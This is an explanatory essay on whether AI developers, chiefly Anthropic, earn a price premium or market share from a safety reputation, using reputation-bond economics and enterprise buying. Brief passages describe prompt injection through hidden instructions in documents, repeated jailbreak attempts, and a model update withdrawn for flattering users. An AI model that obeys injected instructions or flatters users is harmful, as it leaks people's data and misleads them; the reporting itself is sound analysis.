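# Whether a safety reputation earns AI developers higher prices or a larger market share

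## What a safety reputation is and how AI models are sold

A safety reputation is what buyers, investors and staff believe, accurately or not, about how careful a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) is. A developer earns a safety premium if this reputation lets it make more money than an equally capable rival with a worse one. It is an open question whether any developer does. The main test case is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has tried to set it apart as the developer that takes safety most seriously, and Fortune (2026) credits that stance with assuring corporate buyers that Claude carries less risk than competing models.

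The question matters because most of developers' safety promises are voluntary. Economists have shown that the threat of losing a price premium can make a seller keep a promise that no court enforces. If safety earns nothing, a developer that drops its promises loses nothing in the market, and only regulation or the principles of its own people might stop it.

Seven outside experts reviewed nine companies for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models came near specified danger thresholds. In a summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says it publishes grades because competition may reward profits over safety, and grades that anyone can compare put pressure on a company's reputation.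 That pressure needs somebody to act on it, such as a customer or an engineer choosing between employers. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) thought that a better reputation for safe development would "probably" help a company attract talent and customers, but they based this on surveys of public concern about AI, not on sales figures.

### Three meanings of "safety"

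Buyers and surveys use the word "safety" for at least three things. The first is data security and compliance, meaning that the supplier keeps the customer's information private and satisfies the customer's regulators. The second is reliability, meaning that the product behaves predictably and does not make things up, or "hallucinate". The third is restraint over catastrophic risks. This is close to what Delaney and colleagues in AI policy mean by safe development, which is building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or lend themselves to large-scale misuse. Sales pitches mix these meanings. At an Amazon conference in 2024, Amodei said that Anthropic could make its models "safe, secure, reliable, lower hallucinations", CIO Dive reported.

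A 2026 dispute over stored data showed that data security can conflict with restraint. Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, are two versions of the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and a wider release. From 9 June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required every prompt and answer to be stored for 30 days, even for organisations whose agreements had previously meant that nothing was stored. Anthropic's reason was to detect misuse, since some attacks become visible only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through.

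Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the models difficult to use on those terms. In September, Anthropic offered a compromise, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). Customers could store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems would scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer's staff, without requiring review by Anthropic employees. On 23 November, Bonifacic reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month before Anthropic announced its own, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

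Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention back until the new system was ready. Yet in the same announcement it argued that checking each exchange separately and then discarding it is not enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse. By its own reasoning, then, it temporarily accepted weaker detection for some customers because they valued privacy. Monitoring can help customers too, for example by helping a bank find out that somebody has stolen its login credentials. But a buyer who pays extra for privacy is not paying for monitoring, and may pay more to avoid it. The retention rule may also have reduced Anthropic's sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it among the reasons for the company's slower third-quarter growth, alongside unpopular Claude releases and a strong rival model. This is a commentator's interpretation, and it doesn't estimate how much each cause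 contributed.

Some of the reward for data security may never reach the developer. Amodei pointed out in 2024 that customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud did not have to rely on a young startup's security, and said he would have had the same doubts in their place. Other companies can also earn the certificates that show compliance. Anthropic holds one under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The certificate gives purchasing departments a document for their records, but it does not commit Anthropic to withholding a dangerous model.

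Safety can conflict with reliability in the product itself. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, a note from a research firm that advises corporate technology buyers, reports that Fable 5's safeguards can block queries on certain subjects in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. This is a sensible precaution for a company worried about engineered pathogens or automated hacking. But a customer's security team with a legitimate question about malicious code gets a different model from the one it chose, and might well call that unreliable. If customers reward predictability alone, they give the developer a reason to make such interventions rarer.

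Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, makes the opposite complaint. Khlaaf argues that Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors, and also describes its safety image as a marketing "veneer". The first criticism holds only if reliability and restraint are separate, so that a company can put effort into one at the expense of the other.

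Restraint differs from data security and reliability in who gets hurt when it fails. A leaked file or a wrong answer harms the customer, who can complain, sue or leave, while a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic tells prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the harm. A customer who pays more to lower that risk bears the full cost but gets a tiny part of the benefit.

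Suppose a bank pays extra for Claude because its records stay encrypted with keys it controls and the answers contain few mistakes. Neither changed when Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, so the bank had no reason to stop paying, and its premium, however large, gave Anthropic no incentive to keep the pledge. The bank also could not easily have checked beforehand whether the pledge was sound. It can audit where its data is stored and test the model on its own work, but it cannot observe what a developer would do on reaching a danger threshold.

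The three could be linked if buyers treat restraint as a sign of general carefulness and reason that a company willing to hold back a dangerous model will also protect their files. A broken pledge would then damage trust in the company as a whole and put even a premium for data security at risk. Only buyers' behaviour can show whether they reason this way.

### How developers sell their models

Individuals mostly pay a monthly subscription fee for a chatbot and related tools, and organisations can buy subscriptions by the seat. The fee does not always cover everything. For example, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its paid plans only until 22 June 2026, after which subscribers needed usage credits to use it.

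Companies that build AI into their own work or products usually buy access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer charges by the token, a small chunk of text. At its launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output. A job with two million tokens of input and 200,000 of output therefore cost $30, $20 for the input and $10 for the output. Spending rises and falls with use. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* listed the amount of usage under contract among the things investors would want to know. That amount also matters when studying reputation, because spending that isn't under contract can fall soon after a scandal.

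Cloud companies also resell the models. Customers can use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry. Buying through an existing cloud provider saves work, because adding a new supplier that handles sensitive data can require a company to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Some buyers therefore choose whichever model is already available on their cloud, regardless of what they think of its developer.

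Resale also complicates revenue comparisons. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 6 to 10%. Any analysis that attributes a revenue gap to a safety reputation needs to adjust for this modest difference first.

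The resellers have their own interests. Google sells competing models. Amazon resells Claude, owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft at no less than $269 billion in total. Rijo also notes that Anthropic has no advertising business, so its income depends on people and companies choosing to pay for its models.

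Most large customers use several models at once, a practice that economists call multi-homing. Organisations rely on seven AI models on average, according to a survey by the networking company F5 reported in International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026). F5 sells to companies with complicated systems, which may bias its figure. In principle, multi-homing makes it easy for customers to punish a careless developer, because they already have accounts with other developers.

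Moving established work to another model is slow. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model inside a working AI system in the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Of that group, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of additional engineering, 36% said it took more than a month, and only 13% said it was close to effortless. A company facing that much work may overlook a developer's safety lapse that did it no direct harm. New projects are easier to send elsewhere, so a loss of trust might first affect where customers place new work.

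### What form a premium could take

The simplest benefit a safety reputation could bring is a higher price. If a job costs $30 with Claude and an equally capable model would do it for $25, but the buyer stays with Claude because they trust Anthropic to be careful, the extra $5 is a safety premium. In practice, it is hard to find two equally capable models to compare, and a buyer may pay more for the better one and mention trust only afterwards.

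A developer could instead charge the same as its rivals and sell more. It gains from each extra sale only what is left after the cost of running the model, which is high for large models. High revenue is therefore weak evidence of a premium unless the margin is known.

Investors could also pay for a safety reputation, by providing more money or by asking for less in return. For example, an investor might accept 1% of a company for $10 billion when a similar company without the reputation would have had to give up 1.25%. Such a premium has less influence on the company's later conduct, because investors cannot take back money they have already handed over, though a broken promise could still hurt the share price and the next round of funding. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is poor evidence that investors pay for safety, because Amazon also profits from selling services to Anthropic and reselling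 its models.

The premium could also be negative. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow all lawful uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts.

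### The sellers

Anthropic's reputation comes partly from its founders, who left OpenAI in 2021 in part over safety, and partly from its legal form. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and regards it more as a sound governance body than as a safety body. Anthropic ranked first in the July 2026 index, with a C+.

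OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, received a C. Its safety reputation comes partly from its broad risk testing, which the panel ranked first, and from its regular reports about malicious uses it has disrupted. But the panel objected that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's internal safety advisory group.

Google also received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Its laboratory, Google DeepMind, has published a framework for handling dangerous capabilities and has strong watermarking of AI-generated material, but the panel could not tell who inside the company can stop a release.

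SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the weakest safety reputation of the large American sellers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that a panel scored it 0.65 out of 4, against 2.66 for Anthropic, and saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Its parent company, SpaceX, also supplies computing to Anthropic, which agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for it through 2029 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

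The makers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France, publish their models' parameters so that anyone can run the models or sell access to them. DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades in the index. The panel urged all four companies to publish a full safety framework, and attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to their country's regulations. Customers who run such a model on their own machines do not have to trust its maker with any data, so these sellers have an advantage in data security that does not come from restraint.

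## How a price premium can hold a seller to its promises

Customers of AI developers, like buyers of many other goods, often have to rely on promises that they cannot check beforehand and no court will enforce. Economists have worked out when the prospect of repeat business makes sellers keep such promises. As early as 1776, Adam Smith observed that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other workers of equal skill because customers trusted them with precious metals. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, turned this idea into a model and asked how high a price has to be before a seller prefers to keep its word.

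### The quality-assuring price

Klein and Leffler assume that managers care only about money and that no court would enforce a promise about quality. In their model, buyers know what goods cost to make, but before buying they can tell only whether quality falls below some minimum. After buying, they learn the true quality and tell one another at no cost, so a seller who cheats one buyer loses all of them from the next period on.

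Suppose that a careful version of a product costs $100 a year to supply and a careless version costs $60, and that buyers cannot tell them apart until the end of the year. If competition pushes the price down to $100, a careful seller only covers its costs. A careless seller makes $40 per customer in the first year and then loses its customers. Cheating is still more profitable, because those customers would have brought in no profit at careful quality. Buyers anticipate this and refuse to pay more than $60, so nobody supplies the careful version, even if many buyers would have paid $100 for it. In this model, word of mouth is not enough to keep sellers careful, however fast it spreads.

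A higher price benefits both kinds of seller, but the careful one collects it every year and the careless one only once. Assuming an interest rate of 10% and payments at the end of each year, a careful seller charging $102 earns $2 a year forever, worth $20 today. A careless seller charging the same price earns $42 once, worth about $38, so cheating is still more profitable. At $104, the careful seller earns $4 a year, worth $40, and the careless seller earns $44 once, also worth $40. So $104 is the quality-assuring price, the lowest price at which keeping the promise pays as well as breaking it. The $4 premium equals the interest rate multiplied by the $40 that cheating saves. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money" that buyers pay to get what the seller promised.

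The premium needed to hold a seller to its promises rises with the interest rate, because a seller who discounts future profits heavily cares less about losing them. The premium also rises with the amount the seller would save by delivering the worst quality that could pass for what it promised.

The margin that gives a seller a reason to keep its promises is the gap between the price and the costs it could avoid by not supplying the product. Avoidable costs include rent on a machine the seller can return, but not money already spent on a machine that nobody else wants. If much of the cost is sunk in this way, an ordinary competitive price may already contain enough margin to hold the seller to its promises. This could apply to AI developers, who spend heavily on training a model before selling access to it and have to recover that money from later sales. They may earn a wide margin over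 running costs even if nobody pays extra for safety. Whether a developer would lose that margin after breaking a safety promise is a separate question.

Klein and Leffler also acknowledge that the premium needed to assure quality may exceed what the better quality is worth to buyers, who would then buy the minimum quality instead. An AI developer's restraint over catastrophic risks is vulnerable to this problem because most of the benefit goes to people other than the customer.

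### Why the premium need not show up as profit

At $104 every careful seller appears to earn $4 more than it needs, which should attract new sellers. They cannot win customers by charging $103, because buyers would take the lower price as a sign that the seller meant to cheat. In Klein and Leffler's model they compete by spending on brand capital, which means things that would lose their value if customers left, such as a logo, an expensive sign or advertising. A seller is willing to spend up to $40 per customer, because $4 a year is a 10% return on $40. Once sellers have spent that much, the premium is only a normal return on the outlay, and no new seller has a reason to enter. The premium still deters cheating, because a seller that cheated would forfeit its brand capital like collateral.

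Klein and Leffler use this to explain why companies pay celebrities to endorse products and even advertise that they have advertised. A buyer who sees such heavy spending can infer that the seller expects a healthy margin for years to come and so has something to lose. Supplying better quality than customers have paid for serves the same purpose, because the seller gives up revenue now that it can recover only through later sales. By this reasoning, a developer that visibly holds back a model and forgoes the revenue is investing in brand capital. Afterwards, only the margin it still expects to earn can hold it to its promises, because the forgone revenue is gone whether it keeps them or not.

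*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) treats building a reputation as an investment. In this account, the premium discourages sellers from cutting quality and repays them for the cost of becoming trusted. A working-paper version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), sets out the arithmetic. A seller with no record can charge only the price of the careless version, $60 in the example above, even if it supplies the careful version at a cost of $100. It loses $40 in its first year, and the $4 premium in each later year is a 10% return on that loss. If the premium were smaller, established sellers would cut quality for a quick gain at the expense of their reputations. If it were larger, many new sellers would enter the market. The price therefore settles at the cost of careful production plus the interest rate times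 the saving from carelessness, which is again $104.

Shapiro warns that someone who leaves reputation out of a company's assets will calculate too high a rate of return for an established seller and may wrongly conclude that it has market power. The opposite mistake is possible while a seller is still building its reputation, because its accounts may show a loss even though it is acquiring the asset that will later earn the premium.

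An AI developer can therefore earn a safety premium and still report an accounting loss, though the loss doesn't prove that it earns one, since companies lose money for many reasons. A developer's spending counts as brand capital, and so as collateral for safety, only to the extent that what it buys would lose value if customers stopped trusting the developer. Anthropic's computing commitments, for example, may not count, because they pay for capacity that other companies might take over. A trained model also works as well after a scandal as before it.

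### When cheating may go unnoticed

Klein and Leffler assume that buyers always discover cheating within one period, and they point out that the premium has to be larger if word spreads less well. A short derivation gives the size of the effect.

Let *m* be the margin an honest seller earns each year, and let *D* be the amount it would save each year by cheating. Let *q* be the chance that cheating comes to light in any year it occurs, and let *L* be the share of the margin the seller would then lose for good. Let *r* be the discount rate, the percentage by which the seller marks down money it will receive a year later.

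Consider a seller who is thinking of cheating for one year. It gains *D*. With probability *q* the cheating comes to light, and from the following year on the seller loses *L* × *m* every year. A permanent loss of that size is worth (*L* × *m*) ÷ *r*. Honesty therefore pays if

*q* × (*L* × *m*) ÷ *r* ≥ *D*,

which rearranges to

***L* × *m* ≥ (*r* ÷ *q*) × *D*.**

The left-hand side, *L* × *m*, is the forfeitable premium, the part of the margin the seller would lose if customers found out it had broken its promise. The right-hand side is the smallest forfeitable premium that makes honesty pay.

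A seller who plans to cheat every year until caught faces the same condition. Call the value of that plan *V*. In the first year the seller earns *m* + *D*. After that it either carries on undetected, with probability 1 − *q*, or it keeps only the reduced margin (1 − *L*) × *m* forever. So

*V* = [*m* + *D* + (1 − *q*) × *V* + *q* × (1 − *L*) × *m* ÷ *r*] ÷ (1 + *r*).

Solving for *V* gives

*V* = [*m* + *D* + *q* × (1 − *L*) × *m* ÷ *r*] ÷ (*r* + *q*).

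Staying honest forever is worth *m* ÷ *r*. Setting *m* ÷ *r* ≥ *V* and multiplying both sides by *r* + *q* gives the earlier condition.

If detection is certain and every customer leaves, the formula gives the same result as the first example. With *r* at 10% and a saving of $40, the seller needs a margin of $4. If the chance of detection is only a quarter, it needs $16. Klerman (2018), in *Reputational Economies of Scale*, derives the same multiple from a formal version of Klein and Leffler's model. In that version, the quality-assuring price is (*r* + *s*) × *c* ÷ *s*, where *s* is the probability of detection, *c* is the cost of careful production, and careless production costs nothing. Subtracting *c* leaves a margin of (*r* ÷ *s*) × *c*. Shapiro reaches an equivalent result in the working paper, which gives safety features as an example of qualities that buyers may struggle to detect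 even after purchase.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The saving stops when the cheating comes to light. A disgraced seller might instead go on cutting corners, having less left to lose. The multiple is then 1 + *r* ÷ *q* instead of *r* ÷ *q*.
- Lost customers never return. If they do, the seller needs a larger forfeitable premium.
- Margin and saving stay the same from year to year. Klein and Leffler note that a seller who expects growth needs a smaller premium, because it has more future business to lose.
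- Buyers never wrongly accuse an honest seller.
- The owners care only about money. People who would keep the promise anyway need no premium at all.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer has yearly revenue of $68 billion and a discount rate (*r*) of 20%, and a broken safety promise has a 25% chance (*q*) of coming to light each year. The multiple *r* ÷ *q* is therefore 0.8. If breaking the promise saves $1 billion a year, the developer needs a premium it would lose if caught of $0.8 billion a year, or about 1.2% of its revenue. That yearly premium is worth $4 billion today, so a 25% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $1 billion, equal to the yearly saving.

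Keeping a safety promise could cost much more than that. If safety delays cost the developer 10% of its revenue, it can save $6.8 billion a year by skipping them. The premium it would forfeit then has to be $5.4 billion, or about 8% of revenue. The table shows how much both results depend on the chance of exposure.

| Yearly chance of exposure | Premium needed if cheating saves $1 billion | The same, as a share of revenue | Share of revenue needed if cheating saves 10% of revenue |
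|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4.0 billion | 5.9% | 40% |
| 10% | $2.0 billion | 2.9% | 20% |
| 25% | $0.8 billion | 1.2% | 8% |
| 50% | $0.4 billion | 0.6% | 4% |
| 100% | $0.2 billion | 0.3% | 2% |

The last column counts every dollar of lost revenue as a dollar of lost profit. That is about right if the developer must pay for computing power whether or not it uses it. If its costs fall along with its sales, a delay costs less. At a 40% margin, losing $6.8 billion of sales costs $2.7 billion in profit, and the forfeitable premium needed is $2.2 billion, or 3.2% of revenue. To forfeit that much, the developer would have to permanently lose customers who supply 8% of its total margin.

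How long customers stay away matters about as much as detection does. If those who leave come back after two years, the developer needs a forfeitable premium of $2.6 billion to offset a $1 billion saving, more than three times as much as if they never return. Growth lowers the required premium. If the developer's margin and the saving both grow by 10% a year indefinitely, under $0.4 billion is enough. In this respect, a fast-growing company is easier to hold to its promises than a stagnant one, provided its growth depends on trust.

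On these numbers, a safety premium too small to notice in a price list could be enough to make a developer keep a cheap promise, such as paying for an outside audit. Making it keep a promise to delay an important release would take a premium large enough to notice in sales or margins, unless broken promises are almost always discovered.

### Which income is at stake

The forfeitable premium includes only income that depends on customers believing the promise. Suppose a developer earns a margin of $27 billion because its model writes the best code. If the developer skips a danger test, the model still writes the best code, so customers who came for the code have no reason to leave. *L* and the bond are then both close to zero, however profitable the company is.

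If a customer left over a safety lapse, the developer would lose its whole margin on that customer, including the part the customer had been paying for capability. A more capable model therefore increases the loss from each departure. But customers also give up more by leaving a more capable model, so fewer are likely to go.

*Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts* (MacLeod, 2006), a survey of how people enforce promises with and without courts, explains that buyers can credibly threaten to stop trading with a seller who cheats only if the product is not worth buying at its lowest quality. Otherwise they will keep buying it, perhaps at a lower price. For most business purposes, an AI model is still well worth buying after its developer drops a pledge about catastrophic risk, so the developer loses only what customers had been paying for the pledge itself.

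A seller has more to lose from breaking a promise if customers take one lapse as a sign of others. Klein and Leffler observe that when buyers respond to one bad product by avoiding everything a company sells, the company risks all of its brand capital on each product. Klerman gives the example of car models sold under the Toyota name, which buyers might judge together. If buyers judge each product separately, the shared name gives no extra assurance. Similarly, an AI developer's promises of data security and restraint make each other more credible only if customers judge them together.

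Extra sales can hold a seller to its promises as well as a higher price can. In the model in *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson 1983), high-quality firms gain customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in more. The seller then stands to lose the margin on those additional sales. The developer in the worked example could get its $0.8 billion by charging about 1.2% more than an equally capable rival, or by matching the rival's price and selling $2 billion more, if it keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar. Sales that bring in no margin add nothing to the bond. Researchers could therefore miss a real bond if they looked only at prices, or infer one that doesn't exist if they looked only at market share.

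Iacobucci (2012), in *Reputational Economies of Scale, with Application to Law Firms*, points out that a firm with more products to sell has more to lose from a damaged reputation but also more to gain in the short run from poor quality. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the saving from poor quality grows with sales. A misuse filter runs on every request, so doubling sales doubles both the saving from switching it off and the profit at risk. A danger test that the developer runs once per model costs the same however many people use the model, so doubling sales doubles only the potential loss. This makes a large developer easier than a small one to hold to a promise to run the test.

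Klerman adds that a larger seller is more likely to get caught selling poor quality, because each unit sold is another chance for someone to notice. If each of 10 customers independently has a 5% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is 40%. With 50 customers it is 92%. This reasoning applies to faults that appear in ordinary use, such as wrong answers or leaked files. Ordinary use would not reveal that a developer had skipped a safety test, so thousands of customers may be no more likely to discover it than ten.

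### When the bond fails

Some promises are hard to secure with a price premium because even a careful seller sometimes has bad luck. MacLeod concludes that repeat purchase works efficiently only when the seller can easily control how the product performs. Otherwise buyers will sometimes abandon a seller who did nothing wrong, which wastes a good relationship and makes honesty less rewarding. Suppose an honest developer has a 5% chance each year of an accident that customers mistake for cheating, while a dishonest one still has a 25% chance of exposure. The premium needed to outweigh a $1 billion saving from cheating rises from $0.8 billion to $1.25 billion, because honesty now removes only part of the risk and the premium is worth less to an honest developer who may lose it anyway.

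The problem is worse for what MacLeod calls innovative goods, such as research, which rarely succeed. A buyer who leaves whenever a short period passes without a success will leave nearly every seller, so the threat of leaving gives sellers almost no reason to try harder. Bonuses for success work better for these goods. Restraint over catastrophic risks is closer to the opposite case, in which things usually go well but occasionally go badly wrong. For such goods, MacLeod favours a warranty, under which the seller compensates the buyer for a failure. The seller's reputation then depends on whether it pays the compensation, which is easier to judge than whether it was careful.

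Baker and Choi (2018), in *Reputation and Litigation*, analyse a seller who can both owe damages and lose customers. They argue that legal sanctions, though costly, have an advantage over reputational ones. An AI developer could offer a warranty backed by damages against a data leak, but could hardly do so against a catastrophe that might be too large to insure.

Delay weakens the bond even when customers are sure to discover the cheating. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a lag. If discovery is certain but takes *n* years, the forfeitable premium has to be at least ((1 + *r*)^*n* − 1) × *D*. At a discount rate of 20%, a $1 billion saving then requires a premium of at least $1.5 billion a year if discovery takes five years and $5.2 billion if it takes ten. Managers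 who expect to have left or sold their shares by then may discount the loss even more steeply.

Cheating may be discovered only when it causes the disaster that the promise was meant to prevent. Suppose that a year of cheating has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and that nothing else would reveal it. The multiple *r* ÷ *q* is then 200, so deterring a developer from cheating to save $1 billion would take a forfeitable premium of $200 billion a year, almost three times the revenue of the developer in the example. Customers cannot pay a premium that large. Regulators or outside evaluators could reduce the premium needed by making earlier discovery more likely.

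For the premium to hold a seller to its promises, customers must also have a better seller to switch to. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers leave a seller that cheats for sellers that haven't. If all the leading developers weaken the same pledge, as several have with their pledges to pause, a disappointed customer gains little by switching. A developer may reasonably expect to lose less by weakening a pledge if its rivals have already done so.

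A price premium cannot keep a seller honest if cheating once earns too much. In Klein and Leffler's model, a price can assure quality only if a cheating seller cannot expand its output too far. At an interest rate of 5%, the increase must be less than 20 times its honest output. Money fails this condition because an issuer can print more at almost no cost, making the gain from cheating almost unlimited, and governments usually supply money themselves. AI developers differ because each extra sale takes computing power and they cannot multiply their capacity overnight. But a careless developer might gain a permanent lead by releasing a stronger model first.

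Suppose that skipping safety work for a year also raises the example developer's chance of winning a dominant position worth $500 billion by one percentage point. This adds an expected gain of $5 billion to the $1 billion the developer saves directly, so the premium it stands to lose must be six times as large to hold it to its promises, at $4.8 billion or about 7% of revenue. Even that may be too little, because customers who later learned how the developer had become dominant would have few alternatives to switch to.

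A premium also fails to deter cheating if everyone knows which period will be the seller's last. The seller will cheat in that period, since it has no later sales to lose. Buyers foresee this and pay only for minimum quality then. The seller therefore has no future premium to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning removes the premium from every earlier period. Klein and Leffler note that this happens only if the final date is known, and that uncertainty about the date can be enough to preserve the premium. But a developer that believes the next year or two will decide which AI company wins is in a similar position to a seller in its last period, because it does not expect its later sales to depend on whether customers trust it today.

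Klein and Leffler suggest that government standards may be a cheaper way to assure quality where the premium would have to be too large. Standards can also make reputation work better. In Shapiro's model, a legal minimum reduces what a seller can save by cheating, and so reduces the premium needed for any quality above the minimum. If the law in the first example required enough care to raise the cost of the careless version from $60 to $80, the saving from cheating would fall from $40 to $20 and the necessary premium from $4 to $2.

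## The case that safety wins business customers

Dario Amodei says Anthropic's founders had no idea at first how the company would make money. He says they then found "synergies" between safety research and building models that companies want to buy. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said, according to Kahn's Fortune profile, *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (2025).

Anthropic's safety research overlaps with what business customers need. Its alignment researchers try to make models follow people's intentions, and its interpretability researchers look inside a model to find out why it gives a particular answer. A company that wants its invoices processed correctly also benefits from a model that follows instructions and whose mistakes engineers can trace. At the Amazon conference in 2024, Amodei said he did not see Anthropic's focus on safety "as being in conflict with having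 the best model", according to CIO Dive.

Amodei also argues that selling to businesses gives Anthropic better incentives than selling to consumers would. Developers that depend on consumers tend to earn money from advertising, which rewards them for making their products addictive.

Kate Jensen, a former head of sales who now runs Anthropic's operations in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work, since it rarely makes things up and follows instructions. Kahn also quotes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who oversees the commercial side of the company, but on pricing, efficiency and company culture rather than on safety as a reason to buy.

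VentureBeat, a technology news site, takes the argument furthest, in an article that calls Anthropic's "safety obsession" the "killer feature" of business AI. It says Claude is more predictable than OpenAI's models, though not more intelligent, and attributes Anthropic's lead among business customers to that predictability. According to VentureBeat, businesses consider developers whose models are capable, then sign and renew contracts with those whose models are reliable.

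### Why a buyer might choose the safer developer

Suppose a bank uses a model to answer a million customer questions a year, and each serious error costs it $200 in refunds and staff time. A model that makes one serious error in every 1,000 answers costs the bank $200,000 a year. A model that makes half as many errors would save it $100,000 a year, so the bank should be willing to pay up to that much more for it. The bank can estimate both error rates by testing the models on its own questions, so it hardly needs to consider the developer's reputation.

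A hospital's model may read letters and forms from outside, and an attacker can hide instructions in one of them to make the model reveal another patient's records, which is called prompt injection. The hospital cannot test every possible attack before it buys, so it has more reason to rely on the developer's reputation.

Kahn found some evidence that buyers do this. Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, said customers had pushed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. The pressure came especially from customers in finance and health care, where mistakes and leaks are expensive. Kahn adds that independent safety tests support the customers' impression. Salesforce is a partner of Anthropic and has reasons to speak well of it, but Johnston's account is still better evidence than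 a developer's own sales pitch, because the customers asked for a particular developer and gave security as the reason.

Some of the work behind that security also helps prevent dangerous uses of AI. Anthropic runs separate AI models, which it calls constitutional classifiers, to screen users' requests and Claude's answers for attempts to get around its rules. Business customers told Kahn that Claude is harder than other models to push into revealing company secrets or explaining how to make a bioweapon. A customer who pays to protect its secrets may therefore also help pay for protection against bioweapons. Delaying a release for safety reasons doesn't give customers a similar benefit.

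Large companies often screen suppliers before comparing their products. An insurer's purchasing department, for example, might reject any developer that cannot document how it tests its models, before the engineers see the price or performance of those models. VentureBeat argues that Anthropic does well in such reviews because it publishes more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the public report on how it tested the model, is 153 pages long, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5 is 60.

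Length alone is not evidence of safety, but VentureBeat also notes a difference in content. Anthropic reported how often attackers succeeded when they could make up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI reported how well its model resisted a single attempt. This matters to an insurer because real attackers try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 87%, and an attacker who learns from each failure would do better.

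Passing a screen brings a developer sales but does not necessarily let it charge more, and the advantage disappears once every leading rival can pass. A screen can also work against a cautious developer. After Anthropic refused to allow all lawful uses of its models, the Department of War designated it a "supply-chain risk". A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, Nolan reports. Another buyer would admire Anthropic's refusal, but a defence contractor's purchasing department might now reject Claude because of it.

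VentureBeat's main argument is that updating a model can disrupt the businesses that use it. For example, a software firm might use a model to sort customers' emails, and its other programs might expect the model to label the important ones "urgent". If a new version writes "high priority" instead, those programs may stop working, even if the new model is more intelligent. Adjusting to a new version is a nuisance for one person, but for a company with thousands of employees using the same automated procedures, it can take up all the time that AI was supposed to save.

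OpenAI gave such firms some reason to worry. It released GPT-5.2 a month after GPT-5.1. Earlier, it had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o within days because users complained that the model had become too flattering. VentureBeat contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which it credits with keeping Claude's behaviour consistent from one version to the next. It attributes this consistency to safety work, arguing that the tools Anthropic uses to look for deception or bias inside a model also reveal unwanted changes in behaviour.

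The fear of disruption is reasonable. Marshall reports that the surveyed companies, which had replaced the model inside a working application, had mixed results and often had to rework the application or return to the old model. But those companies chose to change models, and an update from the same developer may cause less trouble. The same fear also discourages a careless developer's customers from switching.

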